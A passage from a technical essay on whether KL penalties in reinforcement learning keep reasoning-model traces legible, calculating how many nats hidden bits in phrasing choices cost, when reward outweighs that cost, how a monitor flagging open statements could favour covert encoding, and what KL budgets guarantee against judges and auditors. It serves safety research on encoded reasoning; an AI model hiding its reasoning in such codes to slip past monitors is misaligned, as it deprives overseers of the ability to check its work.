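By the same formula, plain reasoning adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Suppose a step has 100 possible results, all equally common across prompts, and the reference writes the right one 98 percent of the time. A policy that always writes the right one adds −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats. Hiding the same result in choices that the reference makes at random would add ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about 230 times as much. If the policy also left out the open statement of the result, that would add still more.

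The open statement carries just as much information about the prompt, but it incurs little KL penalty because the reference's traces already carry nearly all of that information. The penalty therefore favors a policy that openly states whatever the reference would have stated anyway.

That reason weakens as the reference model gets worse at the task. If the reference gets a yes-or-no step right only 5 percent of the time, writing the right result openly adds 3.0 nats to the KL divergence. This example assumes that the right answer then follows without adding any more.

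The policy could instead leave the wrong result in the trace, which adds only 0.05 nats of KL because the reference usually writes it too. Hiding the right result in a choice between two equally likely phrasings adds another 0.69 nats. If the reference gives the right answer one time in ten after the wrong result, always giving it adds 2.3 nats, as in the restaurant bill example. The total is 3.05 nats, almost the same as for the readable trace, so the penalty barely favors the readable version on this step.

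The commenter on Ray's post argued that language models predict grammar more confidently than ideas, so odd grammar raises a KL penalty more than changed content does, and that the easiest way to encode useful information is therefore to change what the text says. The formula supports this wherever the reference model is uncertain about the content. A yes-or-no statement that the reference model gets right half the time adds 0.693 nats to the KL divergence, exactly as much as a hidden bit.

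### The cost of 24 hidden values

Suppose a policy solves a long problem by keeping track of 24 yes-or-no values, and encodes each one in a choice between two phrasings that the reference uses equally often. If it writes the rest of the trace as the reference would, each value adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of 16.6 nats. Over a response of 2,000 tokens, this is 0.0083 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of a third of a nat per token, which is 40 times as large. Their target of 8 nats for a whole continuation would have allowed 11 such values.

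Ordinary changes in wording can easily add up to the same amount: 45 mild preferences for one word over another, at 0.37 nats each, are enough. Ray therefore argued that nobody could clearly separate divergence due to hidden information from divergence due to better performance. The commenter suggested comparing the two models token by token, and perhaps weighting the penalty more heavily on punctuation, common function words and choices between synonyms. A tenfold weight would raise the penalty for a hidden bit at those positions from 0.69 to 6.9 nats. Ray replied that training changes a model's predictions everywhere to some degree, so the two models' predictions would always differ somewhat at those positions.

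Encoding a bit in the choice between two phrasings adds more KL if the reference model favors one of them. Suppose it writes one phrasing with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A random bit requires the common phrasing half the time, which adds 0.105 nats, and the rare one half the time, which adds 2.30 nats. The average is 1.2 nats per bit, so 24 bits would add 28.9 nats.

Uneven choices can still be efficient. If the rare phrasing stands for a value that occurs on only 10 percent of prompts, the average KL penalty falls to 0.33 nats. The policy could also spread a balanced bit over several uneven choices. If the traces standing for 0 and those standing for 1 had equal total probability, the average penalty would return to 0.693 nats, but the policy would have to write and read a more complicated code.

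Reasoning traces have many points where the model is unsure which token to write, though they are a minority of the text. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which roughly 20 percent of tokens had high entropy, most of them connectives such as "wait" and "thus". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost none of the total entropy. If the model could choose between tokens at 20 percent of the positions in a 2,000-token trace, it would have 400 positions to use, and 24 hidden values at one position each would take up 6 percent of them.

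Encoding bits at some of these positions could change the reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often lead the reasoning down different branches. A policy that wrote "wait" to encode a bit might start rechecking a step that was already right. But many other choices affect only the wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution, and that most varied in phrasing or in details of the calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that a choice between "company" and "company's" can have high entropy without being a decision about the reasoning. A long trace therefore probably has room for a few dozen hidden bits, though none of these papers counts how many choices are both balanced and harmless.

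A low divergence per token can also be misleading. For long sequences, Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if the divergence per symbol tended to zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total can still grow without limit, in which case the warden's chance of error falls to zero. In a reasoning trace, encoding a hundred balanced values in 10,000 tokens adds 69 nats in total, or 0.0069 per token. Encoding ten times as many values in a million tokens adds 693 nats, but the divergence per token falls to a tenth, 0.00069. A developer who wants to know how much hidden information a divergence allows therefore needs the total per response.

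### When the reward covers the cost

Encoding is worthwhile under the penalised objective if

gain in expected reward > β × added divergence.

With an illustrative β of 0.02 and the penalty summed over the response, encoding the 24 hidden values reduces the reward by 0.02 × 16.6 = 0.33. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the code has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 33 percentage points to increase the expected reward after the penalty. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β.

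| β | Cost of one balanced bit | Cost of 24 | Most bits a gain of 1 could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.017 | 1,442 |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.33 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 1.66 | 14 |

At 0.1, no improvement in accuracy could pay for all 24 values. At 0.001, an improvement of two percentage points would be enough.

R1-Zero used a coefficient of 0.001, but the row for that value doesn't apply directly to its run, because GRPO rescales rewards and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference. If the policy had learned a code before a replacement, the new reference would write coded traces too, so its q would be close to 1 and continuing to use the code would add almost nothing to the KL penalty.

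How a trainer adds up the penalty can matter more than β. With β at 0.02, the penalty for the 24 values falls from 0.33 to 0.00017 if the trainer gives the whole response one reward and subtracts β times the average divergence per token. GRPO's averaging over tokens doesn't have this effect by itself, because it divides both the reward term and the penalty by the length of the response.

We must measure the gain in reward against what the policy could achieve without the code. An ideal policy would gain nothing from the code, because it keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses. If phrasing is unrelated to success under the reference, the ideal policy keeps using both phrasings equally often and only makes right answers more likely.

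A code can earn enough reward to outweigh its KL penalty only because a real network may be unable to reach the right answer without storing intermediate results in its text. The reward may therefore not increase until the whole code works. If a calculation needs all 24 values, a policy that has learned to encode five of them may earn no extra reward. Training may not find such a code, even if the full code would outweigh the penalty. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a given message more easily than to reason in hidden form.

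When the network can write the values openly, doing so usually incurs a smaller penalty than hiding them. If the reference states each of the 24 values correctly nine times in ten, stating them all adds 2.5 nats of KL, which reduces the reward by 0.05 at a β of 0.02. Hiding them reduces it by at least 0.33, so the readable trace scores higher if accuracy is equal.

That could change if training lowers the reward for stating the values, for example because a monitor flags them. The policy would then have to leave the open statements out, which also adds to the KL. Suppose the reference omits each value one time in ten, independently of the others. Leaving out all 24 then adds 55 nats, and encoding them as well brings the total to 72 nats, a penalty of 1.4, which is more than the reward for a right answer. But if the reference sometimes writes only a brief outline, so that one trace in fifty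 leaves out all 24 values together, the omission adds only 3.9 nats and the total penalty for the coded trace is 0.41. The penalty for the open trace is 0.05, so the coded trace would score higher once the monitor lowered the reward for open statements by more than 0.36.

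## Can text far from the reference still be easy to read?

A large KL divergence means that the policy often writes things that the reference seldom writes, and plenty of such text is clear. By the formula in the last section, a policy that always does something the reference does with probability q has a divergence of at least −ln q, whether the new behaviour is a private code or a change of language.

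Suppose the reference answers English questions in English, starting in German only once in a million times. A policy that always answers in clear German then has a divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the reference also had a one-in-five chance of switching back to English at each of 50 sentence breaks, staying in German would add 11.2 nats, for a total of 25. Anyone who reads German could still follow the answers easily, even though this divergence is larger than the 16.6 nats for the 24 hidden values.

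Habits of style can add far more divergence. Suppose the policy opens each of 100 sentences with "Next", and the reference gives that opening a probability of 0.1 each time. The divergence is 100 × ln 10, or 230 nats, but the prose is still completely readable, if monotonous. Encoding 332 balanced hidden bits would add the same divergence. If the reference's probability of "Next" instead rose to 0.9 after the first ten sentences, the total would fall to about 33 nats.

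A policy can also diverge from the reference by being correct more often. Suppose the reference finds a correct proof of some theorem once in a million attempts, and the policy always finds one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the closest policy with a perfect score keeps only the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions. That policy's divergence here is 13.8 nats, and the reference could have written every proof it writes. If the policy instead always recited the same 3,000-token proof word for word, and the reference's average surprisal on that text were 0.3 nats per token, the divergence would be 900 nats. A mathematician would find the recited proof no harder to read than the others.

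The same thing happens with single words. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a small cat that the reference labels "cat". One policy labels it "kitten" and another "table". The KL divergence is infinite for both policies because the reference gives both words zero probability, even though only "table" is a strange word for a cat.

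### Large divergences in trained models

Reasoning models can be hundreds of nats from ordinary chat models. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, sampled responses from 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models and estimated their divergence from an instruction-tuned baseline, in the same direction as the training penalty. The estimates ranged from about 8 to 474 nats and depended heavily on the prompts. For one model trained with GRPO, the divergence was 8.5 on questions about current events and 346 on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. Long traces can also produce large totals. Over 2,000 tokens, 474 nats would be 0.24 per token, less than the third of a nat that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

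Kini and colleagues did not rate how readable the traces were, but they found that the models with the largest divergences tended to have the worst regressions in behaviour, such as more toxic text or more refusals of harmless questions. A high divergence can therefore be a useful warning that something has changed, but a developer can't tell from it whether the change is in the language, the manners or the conclusions.

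Training may leave most of the text almost unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, using a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 percent of positions after training with DAPO, and at over 98 percent with another recipe, SimpleRL. But 17 percent of a 10,000-token trace is 1,700 positions, and a mild preference of 0.37 nats at each would add up to about 630 nats.

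*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, went further and reversed the sign of the KL term, so that models were rewarded for diverging from the reference. It trained small models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The models often kept solving the problems in legible steps, then added a long tail of random or repeated characters, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks. Adding the tail was the easy way to earn the bonus because it left the reasoning unchanged. These were short runs on small models, and the project's members caution that a model trained for longer might learn to use such tokens in its reasoning.

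Models trained on outcomes do sometimes produce unreadable traces. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, QwQ and the language-mixing R1-Zero often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their traces, while Claude models were more legible. But a high divergence is only weak evidence that a run is illegible if readable runs often reach it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of runs that turn illegible pass 100 nats, and so do 60 percent of runs that stay readable. A developer who gave a run a 10 percent chance of being illegible should raise that only to 14 percent after learning that it had passed 100 nats. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages.

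### What a tight penalty also prevents

A penalty strong enough to discourage hidden codes also discourages some changes that developers want. With β at 0.02 and the penalty summed over the response, the 100 identical openings would reduce the reward by 4.6. The policy would avoid them, which would do no harm, but losing the rare proof would matter. If a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty raises the odds of a correct proof by a factor of 22,000, from one in a million to only about 2 percent, even though correct proofs are perfectly readable. Ten balanced hidden bits would add 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, half as much as the proof.

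*APO* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, gives some evidence of this trade-off. On very difficult problems, the penalty constrained the policy even when the policy had found a right answer. Training without the penalty gave better results on visual mathematics at most steps, though performance began to decline later. The model trained with the penalty did better on general benchmarks throughout, so the penalty had benefits unrelated to legibility.

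### Drift measured from human language

In their October 2026 paper, Sullivan and Koller argue that divergence and legibility are connected after all, and that this is a problem for developers. They conclude that developers who use outcome-based reinforcement learning cannot limit how far a model's language drifts without also limiting how well it performs.

They define language drift as

KL(human ‖ model)

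averaged over prompts, where "human" is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. Nobody can calculate that distribution, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. Like Cachin's measure of concealment, this divergence has the opposite order from the training penalty, so the average runs over human text. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes, a divergence in this order penalises a model for giving too little probability to what the other distribution covers.

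The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for legibility. Suppose a model writes exactly like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half. Its drift is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however bad the gibberish is, because the model is still half as likely as a person to produce any given human text. In the direction used in training, with human text as the reference, 100-token stretches of gibberish at five nats per token would bring the average to about 250 nats.

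Drift can also be infinite when the text is perfectly clear. As with Cachin's measure, this happens if the model uses only one of two phrasings that people use equally often, which adds just 0.69 nats of KL in the training direction. A one-nat limit on that KL would therefore not limit drift in this sense.

### The three theorems

In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning on answers alone allows unlimited drift. They model a training run as a sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. For each prompt, they take the trace that people would be least likely to write and put the best answer after it. They then mix the starting model with a policy that always produces this pair, and keep increasing that policy's weight. The expected reward never falls, the probability of every other trace goes to zero, and the drift grows without limit. The theorem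 doesn't show that a training algorithm would follow such a path, and its reward has no KL term.

The second theorem puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift during supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate a fixed set of traces and answers, and its average error on them never rises, so it cannot give vanishing probability to text that the training data covers. But the limit may be too high to be useful in practice, because it depends on the largest ratio of any response's probability in human writing to its probability in the training data. If each token of some 200-token response were twice as likely in human writing as in the training data, the ratio for that response would be 2 to the power of 200, a number with 61 digits. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run may drift more than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

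The third theorem ties drift to performance. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher expected reward. The proof starts from the policy with the highest possible reward, which puts all its probability on the most likely correct answer to each prompt. By assumption, people give every possible answer some probability, so this policy has infinite drift. Mixing a little of this policy into the best model within a given limit raises the expected reward. Since that model was the best within the limit, the mixture must lie outside it.

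### Does the third theorem concern legibility?

The proof works even if the model never writes an unusual word. Suppose people solve a kind of problem 90 percent of the time, and a model copies their wording exactly in both right and wrong responses, changing only how often it is right.

| Share of wrong answers | Drift, human ‖ model (nats) | Training direction, model ‖ human (nats) |
|---|---|---|
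| 10 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| One in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| None | infinite | 0.11 |

All the models in the table write like people. The last one's drift is infinite only because it no longer makes a mistake that people make. A model that still errs once in a million problems needs a drift of only about one nat. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how steeply reward rises with drift, and that some tasks probably need very little drift.

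The theorem also doesn't apply unchanged to the training penalty. In the training direction, the closest perfect policy is the one Shenfeld and colleagues describe, which keeps the reference's correct responses and drops the rest. Its divergence from the reference is finite, at 0.11 nats in the table and 13.8 nats for the rare proof. A budget below that divergence reduces the attainable reward, but a budget above it doesn't increase the reward any further.

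Sullivan and Koller grant that the answers can shift while the traces stay the same, but argue that this "still undeniably constitutes language drift". If a model writes a human-like argument for a wrong answer and then gives the right one, as in the restaurant bill example, they reason that it must be interpreting the argument differently.

The reply covers only models whose traces stay almost the same. A model can also change which traces it writes, favouring sound arguments that people rarely find. The theorem assumes that people give every possible trace some probability, so such arguments are available if they fit within the length limit. A model that wrote only those arguments would have infinite drift but would be easier to learn from than people are. So reward can require a large departure from human text without making the text less legible. Whether training on hard problems produces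 readable or unreadable departures is an empirical question.

### The experiment on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller tested three base models, Llama and Gemma (about 1 billion parameters each) and Qwen (1.5 billion). They trained each on GSM8K both by reinforcement learning with DAPO and by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, with five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The design draws on earlier work, including *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

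They plotted the readers' success against the length of the partial trace and compared the areas under the curves. A negative number in the table means the reinforcement learning traces were harder to follow than the supervised training traces. In the rows for sibling readers, the guesses came from models trained in the same way from the same base, but with different seeds.

| Readers and checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
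|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside readers, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Sibling readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Sibling readers, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder for outside readers to follow, and the gap did not shrink when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. It made almost no difference for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning tends to solve a task with a small change to the original model. The Qwen base model already gave the right answer first on 41 percent of problems but then went on to invent new questions, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with almost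 no right answers and had to find new behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models that also differ in other ways.

The models did use what they wrote. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell in every run. But the Llama traces they print are more clumsy than cryptic. One begins "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8" and works through the sum line by line, and a person could easily follow it. The test may also give low scores to traces whose information comes late, even if it is clear. The readers never saw a complete trace, so one that restates the facts first and reaches its total in the last line would score poorly at most of the cuts, however clear the full text was.

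We can learn little about KL penalties from the experiment. Sullivan and Koller did not measure KL divergence. They considered an exact calculation intractable and used legibility as a stand-in for drift, so the results cannot show whether legibility and drift are correlated. They trained with DAPO, so no run had a KL penalty, and they say they have not yet tested the third theorem. A sampled estimate of the divergence for each run, like the one Kini and colleagues made, would at least show whether the less legible runs had drifted further from their base models.

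The sibling results matter more for monitoring, because a developer might rely on a second model, trained from the same base on the same problems, to understand the first one's traces. For Llama and Gemma, siblings trained by reinforcement learning followed each other's traces less well than siblings trained on written solutions did. Part of that gap is expected, because the supervised siblings had all imitated the same solutions and so shared a style. Qwen's siblings showed the reverse pattern. Still, the runs that drifted did so in different ways, so a developer would have to test whether a sibling can read the traces before using it as a monitor.

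## What does a KL budget of a given size guarantee?

A small KL divergence guarantees a low limit on how often the policy can do something visible that the reference model almost never does, such as writing gibberish. The limit depends on how rare the behaviour is under the reference model and on the total divergence per response.

### How divergence limits a test of the text

Suppose a judge reads each trace and either passes it or flags it as unreadable. The judge could be a person, another language model or a simple word count, as long as the verdict depends only on the text. Let q be the share of the reference's traces that the judge flags, p the share of the policy's traces, and D the divergence KL(policy ‖ reference) over the whole response. Sorting the responses into flagged and unflagged ones splits D into three parts:

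D = d(p, q) + p · KL(among flagged responses) + (1 − p) · KL(among unflagged responses)

where

d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is the divergence between the judge's verdicts on the two models. The other two parts compare how the models spread their probability within each group. Neither can be negative, so d(p, q) can't be larger than D.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a sample cannot increase the divergence between the distributions it might have come from. The inequality holds however sophisticated the judge is. A policy can reach the limit exactly by changing only how often it writes flagged text, while keeping the reference's proportions among flagged texts and among unflagged texts.

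Pinsker's inequality is simpler and looser:

|p − q| ≤ √(D/2)

As a function of p, d(p, q) and its slope are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is never below 4, so d(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². The same inequality limits how well anyone can tell the two models apart from one response. If the response is equally likely to come from either model, no test can pick the right one with a probability above ½ + ½√(D/2), which is 61 percent at 0.1 nats.

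The table shows the highest share of the policy's traces that a judge could flag at each divergence. One judge flags 0.1 percent of the reference's traces, and a second flags one in a million.

| Total divergence per response (nats) | Judge flags 0.1% of reference, Pinsker | Judge flags 0.1% of reference, exact | Judge flags one in a million, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71% | 22% | 9.5% |
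| 5 | no limit | 80% | 41% |
| 6.91 | no limit | no limit | 55% |
| 13.82 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

These are worst cases. A policy at 5 nats has probably diverged in many ways unrelated to unreadable text, but the KL divergence alone doesn't rule out that 80 percent of its traces are unreadable. The limit disappears when D reaches ln(1/q), because the policy can then write nothing but flagged text.

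Reasoning traces are long enough to pass that point even when the divergence per token looks tiny. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 2,000 tokens adds up to 20 nats. At 20 nats, a policy could always do something that the reference does once in 485 million responses. To stay at 1 nat over the same length, it would have to average 0.0005 nats per token. Many traces are longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that its trillion-parameter reasoning model averaged 6,368 tokens on competition problems that it and four other models all solved, and that the others used more than twice as many. At 0.01 nats per token, 6,368 tokens add up to 64 nats.

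### Where recent training runs fall

Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats and Kini and colleagues' estimates for small reasoning models both exceed the KL divergence at which the 0.1 percent judge's limit disappears.

Some published figures look much smaller. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and measured its KL divergence from the original. After GRPO, the divergence was 0.084 on MATH-500's mathematics problems and 0.019 on IFEval, an instruction-following test. After supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions, the figures were 0.372 and 0.283.

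The figures are probably averages per token. A total of 0.084 nats per response would put the GRPO model in the top row of the table, but that is too small to explain its gain in accuracy. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.4 to 87.8 percent. A judge can tell from the text whether an answer is right, so the data-processing inequality implies a divergence of at least d(0.878, 0.604) = 0.18 nats per response, or 0.24 if the divergence runs in the other direction, assuming that both measurements used the same kind of sampling. If the figures are averages per token, the total passes 6.9 nats after about 80 tokens of mathematics, or about 360 tokens on the instruction-following test.

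GRPO diverged 4 to 15 times less than supervised fine-tuning, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. But even the closest solution can be too far from that model for the table to guarantee anything.

### Why the guarantee stops at the surface

The inequality applies to anything a judge can decide from the text, but encoded reasoning depends on how the policy uses the text. Some signs of that use are visible to a judge, such as an answer that doesn't follow from the trace. If the reference contradicts its own trace in 0.1 percent of responses, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the reference can do so in at most 3.7 percent.

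That helps only if the reference rarely contradicts itself. In the restaurant example, the reference wrote a total of 40 and then answered 44 in 9.5 percent of its responses. The policy can do that every time with a divergence of only 2.4 nats.

The limit is even weaker for a code that uses two ordinary phrasings. A judge who knew the code could check whether each phrasing matched the hidden value. The reference model's phrasing would match by chance half the time. At 0.1 nats, the policy's phrasing could match 72 percent of the time, and at 0.69 nats, the KL that one hidden bit requires, it could always match. A judge who didn't know the code would have no reason to flag either phrasing.

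A small divergence also makes hidden content harder to detect. By Pinsker's inequality, a monitor that sees one response can distinguish a policy at 0.1 nats from the reference at most 61 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing. An auditor who compares many responses can do much better, because the divergences of independent responses add up, and a hundred of them would total 10 nats. But the auditor would learn only that the policy differs from the reference, and would still have to find out what the difference is for.

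The guarantee is also relative to the reference, so it is worth little if the reference's own traces are misleading.

### A coefficient is a price

The table starts from a known divergence, but most training runs fix only the coefficient β. This still limits the divergence if the reward lies between 0 and 1, the trainer subtracts β times the total divergence, and the trained policy scores at least as well on this objective as the reference did. The divergence is then at most the gain in reward divided by β, and so at most 1/β. This limit is 10 nats when β is 0.1, 50 nats at 0.02, and 1,000 nats at 0.001. Lowering this limit to 1 nat would take a β of 1.

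Such a strong penalty reduces performance. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1, and the lower values gave better results. In UK AISI's experiments, with β at 0.02, the penalty made up only 2 to 3 percent of the loss.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had trouble finding a KL penalty coefficient that worked. Once their policy discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty per token no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned the task. They instead built a network whose total divergence could not exceed a given budget.

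Replacing the reference during training removes the limit on how often the final policy can write flagged text, even if each stage has a strict KL budget. If the original reference writes flagged text 0.1 percent of the time and each stage has a budget of 1 nat, the policy can reach 22 percent in the first stage. If the trainer then makes this policy the new reference, the policy can reach 88 percent in the second stage and, after another replacement, 100 percent in the third. That final policy is at least 6.9 nats from the original reference, more than twice the sum of the three budgets. DeepSeek replaced the reference in this way when training R1-Zero.

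### How a few tokens can use up the budget

Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows what a policy can do within a strict KL budget. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The policy earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a conversation in which both stayed silent scored fairly well.

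With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to make the teacher silent. Much of the divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty lines, the reference model also gave more empty lines a high probability, so continued silence added almost no divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and rated the reference model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

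These budgets averaged only 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, the average per token fell, but the silences became no rarer at 10 nats and more common at 20. They advise developers to track the total divergence. The task was dialogue, but the same could happen in a reasoning trace. If the first few garbled words make further garbled words more probable under the reference model, most of the divergence comes at the start, and the average over a long trace is small.

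Reinforcement learning on mathematics also concentrates its changes in a few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence from the base model was highest near the start of a response and rose again slightly towards the end, though individual responses had spikes throughout. Replacing a small fraction of the trained model's token choices with the base model's lowered accuracy to the base model's level. The average divergence per token can therefore be low even when a few changed choices have a large effect on accuracy. The paper's figures aren't comparable with the table above because they use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats at any position, however unlikely the token was.

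### How a few prompts can use it up

Trainers also average the penalty over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats is compatible with 6.9 nats on one prompt in 69 and zero on all the others. On those high-penalty prompts, the judge that flags 0.1 percent of the reference model's traces as unreadable could flag every trace. The limit of 3.7 percent would still hold across all prompts, since only about 1.5 percent of traces would be flagged, but it would not limit the rate on the affected prompts.

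Small samples can miss such prompts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a study of what models forget during fine-tuning, estimated divergences from 100 examples. A random sample of that size would miss every affected prompt 23 percent of the time. The training penalty also covers only training prompts, and divergence can vary widely between sets of prompts. Kini and colleagues' GRPO model diverged about 40 times as much on one set as on another.

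### What dividing by length does

If the trainer subtracts β times the average divergence per token from a single reward for the response, the ceiling of 1/β applies to that average. For a 2,000-token trace and a β of 0.02, the ceiling on total divergence rises from 50 nats to 100,000, which is no restriction.

The policy could also reduce its average penalty per token by writing more. Suppose a 2,000-token trace has 20 nats of divergence. If the policy adds another 2,000 tokens that follow the reference exactly, the total stays at 20 nats but the average falls from 0.01 to 0.005 nats per token, and the original 2,000 tokens are no more readable than before.

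### What the estimators optimise

The simplest sample-based estimate of the divergence, K1, is the log-ratio ln(policy/reference) for text the policy wrote. It is correct on average, but *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that it varies widely and can be negative, which a true divergence never is. The paper proposes an estimate with the same average and equal or lower variance. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) adds that the variance of the log-ratio grows with trace length and can drown out the training signal on long traces.

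A KL estimate can have the right average and still train the model wrongly. Changing the policy's weights affects the average by changing both the estimate for each sampled text and how often the policy writes that text. When a trainer puts the estimate into the loss and differentiates it, the software accounts only for the change in the estimate.

The example from the opening section shows how much this matters. There, the reference gives a word probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.9. In the table, the pull is the rate at which the penalty rises as the policy's probability for the word increases. K2 is half the square of the log-ratio, and K3 is the estimate x − ln x − 1 that GRPO uses.

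| Penalty in the loss | Average value (nats) | Average pull |
|---|---|---|
| Exact divergence | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| K1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| K3 | 0.37 | 4.4 |

K1 gives the correct KL divergence on average, but its gradient averages to zero. Suppose the policy writes the favoured word with probability 0.9. The derivative of K1 with respect to that probability is 1/0.9 when the policy writes the word and −1/0.1 when it doesn't. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these become 1 and −1, which cancel whatever probability the reference gives the word. A developer could therefore log the correct divergence throughout a run while the penalty did nothing, on average, to reduce it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives these properties in general, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the same warning about differentiating sampled log-ratios. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes combining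 K3's value with K2's gradient.

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 both in the loss and as a deduction from the reward. K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and when training stayed stable, the results resembled those with no penalty. K3 in the reward made training collapse. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the policy trains on its own fresh samples, because it also counts later divergence against the earlier tokens that led to it. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, but K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy.

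Large training systems often save time by using samples from a slightly older policy, and then none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient. The penalty may still help keep training stable. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training on old samples. In an ablation for *Ring-Zero* without a KL penalty, the probabilities computed during training drifted away from those computed during sampling until the reward crashed. Stability is a good reason to keep the penalty, but stable training does not guarantee readable reasoning.

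### What changes when the direction changes

Putting K3 in the loss trains the policy as if the penalty at each token were KL(reference ‖ policy) instead of the intended KL(policy ‖ reference). The table compares the two directions for a single position.

| Change at one position | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing goes from 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Token goes from 0.1% to 90% | 5.9 | 2.3 |
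| Token goes from one in a million to 90% | 12.1 | 2.3 |

In the intended direction, a token to which the reference gives almost no probability adds far more to the penalty than one that is merely rare, while in the opposite direction the two add the same amount. But when a policy nearly always picks one of two equally common phrasings, the opposite direction gives the larger penalty, so it would discourage a highly reliable code more strongly. GRPO's usual penalty may therefore be weaker against open gibberish, and stronger against some hidden codes, than its formula suggests. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not legibility, so their experiments don't test this.

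The guarantee also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If a developer knows only that KL(reference ‖ policy) is 0.1 nats, the judge who flags 0.1 percent of the reference's traces could flag up to 10 percent of the policy's, compared with 3.7 percent if KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.1 nats. At 1 nat, the limits are 64 percent and 22 percent. *Retaining by Doing* reports KL(reference ‖ policy), so its divergences can't be looked up in the first table. A developer has to check the formula and not just the name, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(policy ‖ reference) the "forward" divergence, while Shah and colleagues call it "reverse".

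## Does a better reference model close the gap?

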